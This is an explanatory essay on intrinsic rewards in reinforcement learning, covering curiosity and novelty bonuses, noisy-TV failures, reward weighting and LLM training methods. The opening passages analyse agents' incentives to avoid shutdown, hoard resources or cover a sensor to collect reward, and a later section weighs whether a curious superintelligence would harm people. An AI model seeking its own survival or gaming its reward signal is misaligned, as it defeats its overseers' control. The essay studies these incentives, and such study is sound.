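Capping the reward at each step doesn't help much either. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can never earn more than 1 per step, but it still has a strong reason to survive, because each further step earns another point. An agent rewarded for reducing its drive earns 0 per step while satisfied. If being switched off also earns 0, a satisfied agent loses nothing by being switched off, and even gains slightly by avoiding future shortages. But a hungry agent with food in reach would lose the reward for its next meal.

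Even a satisfied agent can have a reason to accumulate. If its supply might fail, it gains from any precaution that sacrifices less reward than the expected shortage would. Such precautions could include hoarding or guarding the supply, though discounting and a penalty for effort limit them. Satiation thus weakens the incentive to acquire without limit, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stop at a modest store.

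Whether stopping is also a defect depends on what satisfies the need. A robot whose only need is charge stops once it is charged, before it has done any work. If its owner instead made the amount of dust on the floor a regulated quantity, with a setpoint near zero, the robot would stop when the floor was clean, unless it could get the same reward by covering its dust sensor.

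## How a novelty term can pay for the wrong experience

An agent whose needs are met may stop, but a curious agent can nearly always find something new to do. A novelty term may keep the agent busy with experience that teaches it nothing, or lead it to learn in ways that harm others.

### Playing without seeing the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents could learn from curiosity alone. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., Pong with a learning agent on each side, two robot-control tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. In the main experiments, curiosity was the agents' only reward, and the researchers used the game score only to measure how well the agents played.

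The reward was the error of a network that predicted the next image from the current image and the agent's action. The researchers compared four ways of representing images for that network: raw pixels, the output of a network with fixed random weights, features that help reveal which action the agent took (as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module), and features from a network trained to compress images.

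The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agent, because that signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for instance, an agent that earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive would get a high score without any curiosity. With the signal removed, losing a life only returned the agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start of the game no longer earned them much reward.

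In 75% of the Atari games, agents with the action-revealing features scored higher than an agent that moved at random. Agents with random features did so in 70%. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk. The two Pong players learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator broke down.

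Some of what the agents learned carried over to new levels. Agents that had explored the first level of Mario got further in the second than agents that started there. On a level with night-time colours, only the agents with action-revealing features benefited from earlier exploration.

Doing better than random play is a weak test, and the design of the games explains part of the success. Each brick removed in Breakout makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, who want to keep people interested, tend to put the points where the novelty is. Where points and novelty did not coincide, or the agent explored inefficiently, curiosity could do worse than random movement, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Cleaning a flat differs from these games because nobody has arranged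 for each clean patch of floor to reveal something new.

### The noisy television

The same researchers then built an environment in which curiosity should fail. They started with a maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a point only for reaching the room furthest from where it started. An agent with no other reward never found that room. With a curiosity term added, the agent typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

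Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training. Like the coin screen in the robot's hall, the television lets the agent earn reward indefinitely, here by switching channels. Even features that reveal the agent's actions may not filter out this noise, because a change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can find an orderly event as unpredictable as a random one if its model is too simple, its learning algorithm is poor, or it cannot see everything that affects the event. They built the maze because they had not noticed the problem in their games.

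Researchers have tried many remedies since 2018. Random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, only partly helps. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a test in a maze of four rooms, one of which showed a new random number at every step. An agent with this reward spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. But the random numbers lowered success rates only modestly, by about 11% for the first agent and 8% for the second.

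A more direct remedy is to reward improvement in the model instead of its errors, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a reward of this kind, but still describes robust exploration near such distractions as an open problem. One difficulty is measuring improvement. Suppose a neural network is trained on a coin toss that lands heads. It will then predict heads a little more strongly, so its error on that toss falls, and an agent rewarded for this fall is rewarded as if the model had improved. The next toss may push the weights back and produce another reward. In experiments in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), rewarding raw errors failed completely when some cells of the world were random, and rewarding the one-step fall in error could do worse than moving at random.

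Tests have also become more demanding. *CIG* (2026) overwrites part of the agent's view with random content that changes only when the agent takes a particular action. The agent therefore controls when the content changes, but not what appears.

### An alarm and a display

These failures could come from the reward or from the agents' imperfect learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, separate the two by asking what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly.

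The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but keeps the display off. Play keeps the display on, and pressing buttons makes it show a digit that the agent controls and a random colour. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, and it already knows the rule behind the display, so it can learn nothing from playing.

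Inspecting gives better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected could use its own records to produce a convincing record of a playing agent's experience, because it heard the same alarm and can invent the colours by tossing a coin. An agent that played cannot reconstruct what an inspection would have shown. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never ring, so in the worst case the agent can only guess, with an error of ½. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2. Viteri and colleagues call a policy strictly dominated if another policy's records can reproduce its experience in every possible world, but not the reverse.

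Yet three familiar novelty terms lead the agent to play:

- A count bonus of 1/√N applies here to the symbols that the machine shows, of which there are four. After an inspection nearly every observation is a zero, so 100 observations earn about 20 points. Playing spreads the sightings over more symbols and earns about 30. For any run of at least 64 observations, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
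- Surprise makes no distinction between an answer and noise. The inspection returns the answer together with a random colour, which carries 2 bits, and starting in play mode returns one of four random symbols, which also carries 2 bits. After that, the active display supplies 1 bit of random colour at every turn, while the blank display supplies none. A more patient agent makes the same choice, since the result holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
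- Empowerment is worth 1 bit at the active display, where the buttons change the digit, and nothing at the blank one, where they have no effect.

The maximum occupancy principle does somewhat better in a separate example. The agent can read an unknown bit, which has one certain result, or move at random to one of two uninformative states. The principle rewards varied actions and varied results, so the best policy makes the three possible outcomes equally likely. The agent therefore learns the bit's value only a third of the time.

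Schmidhuber's compression reward is harder to assess because it depends on the compressor. Viteri and colleagues consider two buttons, one that reveals a fact about the world and one that gives a random bit. They prove that, for any compressor fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that some reward-maximising policy presses the random-bit button. A compressor told which facts are in question might avoid this, but they leave that case open.

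### When a slower lesson earns more

A reward for changes in the agent's beliefs removes the attraction of the display, because random colours do not change what the agent believes about the alarm. But the choice of measure matters. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a possible world before an observation, and p the probability it assigns afterwards. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three alternatives, each summed over all possible worlds: the squared change (p − q)², known as the Brier reward; the Hellinger reward, (√p − √q)²; and the absolute change, |p − q|.

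All four lead to inspection in the alarm example whenever the discount factor is below 1. To separate them, the researchers use sixteen equally likely worlds, which correspond to the possible values of four unknown bits. One initial action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected rewards are:

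| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 2.71 |

An agent that maximises either of the last two rewards chooses the slower path and gives up the fourth bit for good.

When the novelty term is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent gains by making many moderate changes to its beliefs. Before the first observation, each of the 16 worlds has a probability of 1/16. Learning everything at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the others' by 15/16 in total, which earns 1.88. No single observation can earn more than 2, however much it reveals. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, which earns 1. Learning three bits in turn therefore earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 =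 2.71.

Splitting a lesson into steps does not change the total information gain or Brier reward. If the agent learned all four bits one at a time, the undiscounted Brier rewards would be 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 15/16, the same as for learning them at once. The agent gets more reward only by ending up with better evidence.

### Which rewards pass

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward are both higher for one policy than for another whenever the first yields strictly better evidence. The result holds when there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, and it counts the rewards without discounting.

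The alarm example breaks the first condition because the alarm could ring after any number of steps. The two rewards still favour inspection if the agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps or discounts the future. But if it adds up its rewards forever without discounting, every policy yields the same 2 bits of information. An agent that plays instead of inspecting eventually hears any alarm that rings, and after a long silence it becomes nearly certain that none will. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, so skipping the inspection doesn't reduce its total reward, although at every finite time it is still wrong in some possible worlds.

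The paper also constructs a score that increases with every strict improvement in evidence, even with infinitely many worlds. It lists the experiments an agent could have performed and measures how well the agent's records reproduce the results of each. It isn't a practical reward, since no algorithm can calculate it in every case. No score can make complete exploration possible when performing one irreversible experiment rules out another.

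The researchers tried simpler versions in 22 small sets of worlds, where the agent planned three steps ahead. One version reproduced longer experiments better than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. This is weak evidence for that version, because they designed the comparison after seeing the cases, and an earlier test with criteria set in advance had produced no wins over the Brier reward.

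These proofs concern agents that already follow the best policy for their reward. An agent in training tries many things, so its training history may contain the answer that its final policy would skip. It may also never discover the display. The proofs show what each reward encourages, but not how often a trained agent would go wrong. The worst losses also depend on choices the agent cannot undo, since a robot that can leave the coin screen and open another door loses only time.

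### Novelty in text

When a language model produces text, the only noise comes from its own choice of tokens (words or parts of words). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning setup for such models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added.

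Some training methods give a curiosity bonus for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's text is according to its own predictions. If the model assigned each token a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, while a jumble of words with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per token has a perplexity of 1,000. Original arguments and nonsense can both have high perplexity, but a model rewarded for perplexity alone would get more reward for nonsense. A reward for correct answers can limit this where answers are easy to check. In open-ended writing, the designer needs some other way to tell an unusual idea from an incoherent one.

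Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to such bonuses even when the text makes sense, because the bonus depends on the model's output and not on how anything outside the model responded. They cite two training methods that use perplexity in this way, and a study that measures how varied AI research agents' proposals are. They acknowledge that variety can help, because an agent with many different plans is less likely to fail on all of them. But an agent doesn't learn which of ten hypotheses is true by producing them.

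Their example compares two agents that study a new material. The first generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses. Only the second is curious by their definition, which requires an agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for the improvement it expects, and retain the improvement after the observations have left its context (the text it can take into account at once). An agent that also chooses its own questions is curious in a fuller, open-ended sense.

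On this definition, most current language-model agents explore by chance. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message is interacting, but it may not have run the program to learn anything. Saving notes about past mistakes changes the agent's later behaviour, but does not by itself lead it to look for the experiments it would learn most from.

The hardest case for the argument is in-context learning, where a model predicts better as relevant observations accumulate in its input. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but reply that the model does not choose its actions in order to predict better, and that the improvement disappears once the text is removed. The second reply is weaker than the first, because a person who forgot every answer by the next morning could still be curious during the day. Retention seems necessary for benefiting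 from curiosity more than for having it.

Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the definition of curiosity closely follows his theory, so the claim that current agents are not curious depends partly on accepting that theory. But the researchers also propose tests that do not depend on how curiosity is defined. An experimenter could offer the agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one, or check whether its predictions improve more than those of an agent that never saw the observations. When an agent's internal workings are hidden, the researchers conclude only that nobody has demonstrated that it is curious.

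WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions using only rewards based on those hypotheses. In that system, rewarding prediction errors worked better than rewarding learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

### What a curious agent might do to people

Some people have proposed curiosity as a way to make powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind. He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023). A few months earlier, in remarks reported by The Decoder, he had compared people to chimpanzees, which he said humans respect and would not exterminate.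 Schmidhuber has also suggested that curious machines would take an interest in people.

The argument has some force because people are a complicated and irreplaceable source of information, and an agent that destroyed them would lose the chance to learn more from them. A patient agent rewarded for information gain therefore has a reason to keep people alive, at least for a time.

Novelty terms give an agent little reason to treat people well, because none of them measures how well people are doing. An agent can learn as easily from someone's suffering as from their happiness, and it may learn more by experimenting on people than by watching them. A biologist can be fascinated by beetles and still pin them to a board. Dazed (2023) made the same point about humanity, whose curiosity about nature has not stopped it from destroying rainforests and wiping out species. Chimpanzees are endangered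 too, so Musk's comparison with them is only slightly reassuring.

The agent might also find something more interesting than people. An agent able to rearrange matter would compare humanity with whatever it could build from the same resources, not with lifeless planets, as Musk did. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence devoted to truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths. An agent rewarded for surprise would get more reward from a good random number generator than from any civilisation. Under Schmidhuber's own formula, the agent would get no reward from people once it could no longer improve its predictions about them.

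These objections show that the reward does not reliably protect people, but not that a curious AI would harm them. That would depend on its abilities, its other rewards and what people allowed it to do. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people mostly value truth because it helps them achieve other goals. If an AI is curious for the same reason, the goals its curiosity serves are what matter.

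A mathematical result shows that exploration can be dangerous even when an agent has no interest in people. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. Such an agent can never permanently stop testing alternatives, because an action that has always been harmless or useless might one day lead to something better.

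They prove that, for any event, the strongest kind of such agent will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to. The proof assumes that no course of action yields almost the maximum reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The reasoning resembles that for repeated gambling. If each test of an unknown action carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one is 63% after 100 tests and 99% after 500. Many theories of reinforcement learning avoid this conclusion by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

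Cohen and colleagues emphasise the danger to the agent, but because the theorem covers every event, it also applies to harm to a person. It does not specify when the harm would happen, and the agent might lose the ability to cause it before then. The result also applies only to agents that explore extremely thoroughly, which no household robot does. Exploration without a novelty term can also create this danger. Two of the agents they discuss explore when they expect enough information gain, but another explores by acting for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true.

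One alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing agents that explore on their own. Information gain is still useful for deciding when to seek guidance, but safe exploration depends on a mentor who knows what to avoid.

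## Putting both terms in one reward

Designers who want an agent to seek good outcomes and also to explore usually add the two terms together:

reward = hedonic term + β × novelty term

The weight β sets how many points of pleasure one unit of novelty is worth. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically fix β in advance and tune it by hand, although the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and states.

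### Why β is hard to set

Suppose the vacuum robot has found a source that gives 1 point at every step. A cluttered side room holds a better source, which gives 3 points a step, but the robot will find it only on its tenth visit. Until then, the room gives only a visit-count bonus of β/√N on the Nth visit. The robot has visited the first source so often that the bonus there is close to zero.

A robot that compares only immediate rewards returns to the room as long as β/√N is more than 1. It makes the tenth visit only if β is greater than √10, about 3.16. With β at 3.1, the ninth visit earns 1.03 points but the tenth would earn 0.98, so the robot stops one visit before the discovery. Looking further ahead doesn't help unless the robot expects to find something in the room, because the bonus shrinks with every visit.

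The designer doesn't know in advance how long the search will take. If the source took a hundred visits to find, β would have to exceed 10. Setting β high to be safe wastes steps, because the robot makes about β² visits to every empty room before moving on. That is ten steps per empty room when β is just above 3.16, and about a hundred when β is 10.

The right β also depends on which novelty term it multiplies. If the designer keeps β at 3.17, which is barely large enough for the visit count, but replaces that count with surprise in bits, the coin screen in the hall gives 3.17 points at every step because each flip carries 1 bit. The better source gives only 3 points once the robot can predict it, so the robot would choose the screen forever.

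The weight matters less if the added term has a limited total. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of reward functions found by automated search, adds a drive-based term to the task reward with a weight of 1. The drive covers four needs, such as picking things up, and the agent loses reward whenever a need grows again. If all the needs have positive weights, the total from this term over a run cannot exceed the starting drive, which is at most 1 point, whereas the total from a surprise term has no such limit.

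### A bonus that fades

A designer can also lower β during training, for example steadily from 10 to 0 over 1,000 steps. A robot rewarded for surprise would prefer the better source to the coin screen after step 700, when β drops below 3. But if somebody unlocks a new room at step 950, β is only 0.5, so the robot won't give up 1 point at the known source to look inside. This schedule therefore works better in an environment that stays the same after training than in a home where people move the furniture.

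*ICPO* (2025) uses a schedule of this kind to train language models, with an intrinsic reward based on the model's own probabilities for its answers. The weight rises during the first 40% of training, then falls linearly to its minimum. It is lower early on because the model's choices are so random that it is hard to tell whether an improbable answer is worth learning, and lower late in training because the improbable answers that remain may be noise. The researchers put the peak at 40% because their models were becoming less random but still exploring just before that point. Instead of a single fixed weight, the designer has to choose the schedule's peak, minimum and timing.

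### Separate value estimates

An agent trained on the weighted sum learns a single value estimate for the total. If it values the side room at 3 points, the estimate doesn't show whether those points come from a charging source or from a bonus that is about to disappear. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) calls this an "inseparable mixture" of incentives and proposes that the agent learn a separate value estimate for each term.

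Separating the estimates makes no difference if the agent simply adds them up again. Al-Husaini and Rolf instead combine them with a method called C-MORE, which gives most weight to whichever objective is furthest behind. For one bodily need and curiosity, the agent chooses the action with the highest score:

score = −e^−(V_need − c) − e^−V_curiosity

The priority constant c, set to 5, gives the need priority over curiosity by treating it as less satisfied than it is. Suppose V_need is 2 and V_curiosity is 4, and the agent can either raise V_need by 1 or raise V_curiosity by 3. An agent that adds the values would raise V_curiosity, for a total of 9 rather than 7. Under C-MORE, raising V_need scores −7.4 and raising V_curiosity scores −20.1, so the agent raises V_need. If V_need were already 12, the agent would raise V_curiosity instead.

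Al-Husaini and Rolf compared the two methods in two grid worlds where moving used energy and some squares restored or damaged the agent's energy or health. The agent also earned a curiosity reward for squares it had rarely visited. Each agent had ten runs of 100,000 steps. The table shows the share of steps at which the total reward for a need was significantly negative:

| World and need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
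|---|---|---|
| Small, energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large, energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The C-MORE agent achieved this while still exploring. In the small world it found the three most rewarding squares faster and more consistently than the other agent, and in the large world it explored about equally well. However, Al-Husaini and Rolf set the scale of the curiosity reward by hand and report no search for a better weight in the sum, so a smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

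C-MORE also requires the designer to choose priority constants, and the researchers tested only a few. Multiplying every reward by ten can change a C-MORE agent's choices because the exponentials magnify differences, whereas it leaves a weighted-sum agent's choices unchanged.

### Curiosity only when needs are met

A stricter way to put needs first is to switch curiosity off until the agent has met them. Di Nocera, Finzi and colleagues (2014), in *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting*, gave a simulated robot this reward:

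reward = (1 − w) × extrinsic reward + w × novelty

The weight w is 0 when the robot's energy is below 4,000 units, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum of 6,000. Novelty is 1 minus the share of the last ten observations that match the current one, so a sight becomes fully novel again after ten observations without it.

The robot had to survive for three minutes in a small arena with food, water and obstacles. It learned how often to run three built-in behaviours: avoiding obstacles, eating and drinking. For the first 250 episodes, the curious robot survived for less time than one without curiosity. It then overtook the other robot, reaching full survival at about episode 300 rather than 450. After training, it was also less hungry and thirsty on average. One likely reason is that the robot is rewarded for novelty only when its energy is high, so it has a reason to eat before it has to.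 The curious robot scored 0.61 for safety and the other scored 0.38, but the score depends partly on how often a robot checks for obstacles, and the curious robot did so almost twice as often.

These results provide little evidence about strong curiosity. Di Nocera and colleagues write that the curious robot kept its energy above the threshold, but the average they report after training is 3,720 units, below the threshold of 4,000. Even at the average peak of 4,484 units, w was only 0.24. As written, the formula would be dangerous at full energy, because w would be 1 and the penalty for crashing would be multiplied by zero.

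A gate of this kind also removes the curiosity bonus when the agent may need it most, when it is low on energy and knows of no good source. If the known source in the side-room example kept the robot's energy just below the threshold, w would stay at 0 and the robot would need some other reason to look elsewhere.

### A limit on curiosity itself

Curiosity can also have something like a setpoint of its own. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, reward the agent for being wrong about what comes next, but subtract a penalty for being in unfamiliar territory:

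reward = error of model 1 − α × error of model 2

Model 1 predicts the next state from the current state and action. Model 2 also takes as input what the agent will do after it arrives. This extra input helps only where the agent has settled habits, so a large gap between the two errors indicates a place that is familiar but still hard to predict. If model 1 is off by 5 units and model 2 by 1, the reward with α at 1 is 4. In an unfamiliar place where both are off by 5, the reward is 0.

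The experiments used a simulated space of three rooms connected by doors, with α set from 0 to 7. Each run lasted 150,000 episodes of ten steps. When every episode began at a random point, a higher α led to more accurate predictions, and the agent tended to stay near the doors, where movement was hardest to predict. Its lowest error was 0.87, at α = 7. An agent that moved at random had an error of 0.67, because the random starting points already took it to every part of the space.

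In another test, every episode began in the bottom room, and the researchers counted how often the agent got through both doors to the top room. The random agent got there 145 times on average, far fewer than the curious agent at any value of α. The penalty therefore seems useful when the agent has to travel to find something new. It requires a second model and another weight to tune, and while it helps keep the agent's surroundings familiar, it doesn't protect its battery.

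### Novelty among correct answers

When language models are trained to solve mathematics problems, the reward for a correct answer takes the place of the hedonic term. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or suppresses that answer. If three answers are right and three are wrong, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

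If all six answers are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, argue that GRPO also narrows the model to a few ways of solving each problem. Their method adds a novelty bonus:

final advantage = GRPO advantage + β × novelty

A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The novelty of a correct answer is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other correct answer to the same problem, either from the same group or from a small memory of earlier ones. A wrong answer gets no novelty bonus, however unusual it is. Without this rule, the model could earn the bonus by making new mistakes, which is much easier than finding new solutions.

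Adding the bonus after normalisation keeps small differences in novelty small. Suppose all six answers are correct, five have a novelty of 0.10, and one has 0.12. If the program added these bonuses to the scores before normalising, the five would get advantages of −0.45 and the sixth would get +2.24. Training would suppress five correct answers because of a difference of 0.02. Changing β would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. When the bonus comes after normalisation and β is 1, the advantages are 0.10 and 0.12.

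The order also matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Consider a group with three wrong answers, two ordinary correct ones and one correct answer with a novelty of 0.9. Adding the bonus before computing advantages would cut the advantage of the ordinary correct answers from 1 to 0.49. Adding it afterwards leaves them at 1 and raises only the unusual one, to 1.9.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. With GRPO alone, 47.1% of its answers were correct on average, and it solved 66.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. The novelty bonus raised these figures to 51.1% and 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts from a promising partial answer when the model always gets a problem wrong, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

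They then varied β while keeping the restarts:

| β | Answers correct | Problems solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With β at 5, the model did worse than with no novelty bonus, so the choice of β still matters even when only correct answers earn the bonus. The measure of novelty also mattered. The model solved 73.2% of problems in 16 attempts when the bonus rewarded differences in meaning, 68.2% when it rewarded new sequences of words, and 67.9% when it rewarded answers to which the model assigned low probability.

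The gains were smaller on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, at 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Measuring novelty by meaning added about 200 seconds to each training step. Hu and colleagues tested only mathematics and models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large models or for tasks where a program cannot check the answer.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also gives its bonus only to correct answers, but adds it before calculating the advantages. It caps the bonus at 20% of the reward for a correct answer, so even the least novel correct answer scores well above a wrong one. But the cap offers less protection when every answer is correct. If the program then divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, small differences in novelty can again become large advantages.

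### What remains unsettled about weights

Researchers do not agree on which answers should earn a novelty bonus. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a method called i-MENTOR that gives its bonus only to incorrect answers, the opposite of ExTra. Both rules are defensible, because a model that keeps failing needs to try something else, and one that keeps succeeding may be repeating itself. Another method in the survey, DACE, changes the sign of its term with the difficulty of the problem, penalising certainty on hard problems and rewarding it on easy ones.

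Most of these methods use fixed weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that adapting the weights during training may help. They suggest that using separate policies for exploring and for doing the task may help too, since this has made training more stable outside language models. But they found no study that compares the main novelty methods for language models on a shared benchmark. A weight that works in one study is therefore weak guidance for another, where the novelty term may have a different scale.

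### Inferring the balance from behaviour

The β in the reward function doesn't show which term controls the agent's behaviour. A large weight has little effect on a bonus that has shrunk to almost nothing, and the designer of a trained network may not have separate value estimates to inspect. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, infer the balance from choices. Their model gives each option a utility:

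utility = expected reward + c × expected information gain

The weight c measures curiosity and can change from one trial to the next. The agent usually picks the option with the higher utility, but with some randomness. An observer who sees only the choices and rewards can estimate what the agent believed about each option and which value of c best explains its choices.

For example, suppose the left option has an expected reward of 0.6 and an expected information gain of 0.1, while the right has 0.5 and 0.3. An agent with c above 0.5 will tend to go right, and one with a lower c will tend to go left. If the right option were better on both counts, choosing it would not show which term was responsible. Konaka and Naoki show this in simulations. When one option never gave a reward and the other gave one half the time, a reward-seeking agent and a curious agent both preferred the second. When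 the choice was between an option that gave a reward half the time and one that always did, the curious agent preferred the less rewarding option because its outcome was uncertain.

They applied the method to a rat that chose between two options whose chances of reward changed without warning. The estimated c was negative in almost every trial, so the rat avoided uncertain options more than the expected reward explained. That is plausible for an animal the experimenters had kept hungry. It resembles the 2014 robot's gate, which switched curiosity off, except that the rat's curiosity fell below zero. When the chances changed, c rose, as it should if the rat noticed that its knowledge was out of date.

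The method recovered the correct values of c from simulated choices, but the same model had generated those choices. Konaka and Naoki acknowledge that many models can fit real behaviour if one of their settings is free to change over time. A model in which the rat's curiosity stayed fixed and its desire for reward varied implies that a starved animal sometimes stopped wanting food. They reject that model because of this implausible implication rather than a worse fit to the data. The method also needs long records and assumes that curiosity changes gradually, so it could miss a sudden switch.

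An experimenter has more control over an artificial agent than over a rat. She can repeatedly offer it a choice between a more rewarding option and a more informative one, and vary the differences in reward and information until the agent changes its preference. The reward and information differences at that point give an estimate of c that depends less on the rest of the model.

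## Testing whether an added term helps the agent learn

An experimenter can know how strongly an agent values information without knowing whether this improves its task score. To find out, the experimenter can train the agent with and without the novelty term. A fair test has to try many versions of the reward, because a useful term with a badly chosen weight can do worse than no term at all, as happened in the mathematics experiments with β at 5.

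### The optimal reward method

Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), proposed a general framework for this. Their model was evolution, which shapes what animals find rewarding according to their reproductive success. A human designer can follow the same procedure:

1. Fix the task score, a single number for the agent's whole lifetime.
2. Fix the agent, including how it learns, remembers and plans.
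3. Choose the range of environments in which it should do well.
4. List the reward functions to try, including the task score itself.
5. Let the agent learn from scratch with each reward function in many of these environments, and keep the one with the highest average task score.

In symbols, with F(h) for the task score of a lifetime h:

r* = the reward function r for which the average of F(h) is highest

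The vacuum robot's task score is the area of clean floor. To raise it, the designer could run the robot in 500 simulated flats with a reward of one point for each patch it cleans, then in the same flats with an extra tenth of a point for each new room it enters. If the second reward leaves more floor clean on average, she should install it, even though she doesn't care how many rooms the robot enters.

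The procedure contains two searches. The designer looks for a reward that works across all the flats, while the robot looks for good behaviour in the one flat it is in. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues expected the reward to capture what the environments have in common and the value estimates to capture what is particular to each.

The list of candidate rewards includes the task score, so the best reward on the list can never do worse on average than the task score. The designer needs experiments to find out whether another reward does better, by how much, and why. When one reward beats thousands of others, part of its lead may be due to luck, so the designer should test it again in fresh runs.

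### Boxes that hold food

Singh and colleagues tried the method on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The task score was the number of meals.

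The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version food was available for the whole lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. These were the best rewards they found:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
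|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both versions, a hungry agent received the most reward when it opened a box, even before it ate. When the boxes were empty for the first half, this reward led the agent to practise finding and opening them, so it already knew how when the food arrived.

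The best reward overall led to more meals than the best reward based on eating alone. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which took ten steps on average. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, which usually meant a shorter wait. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

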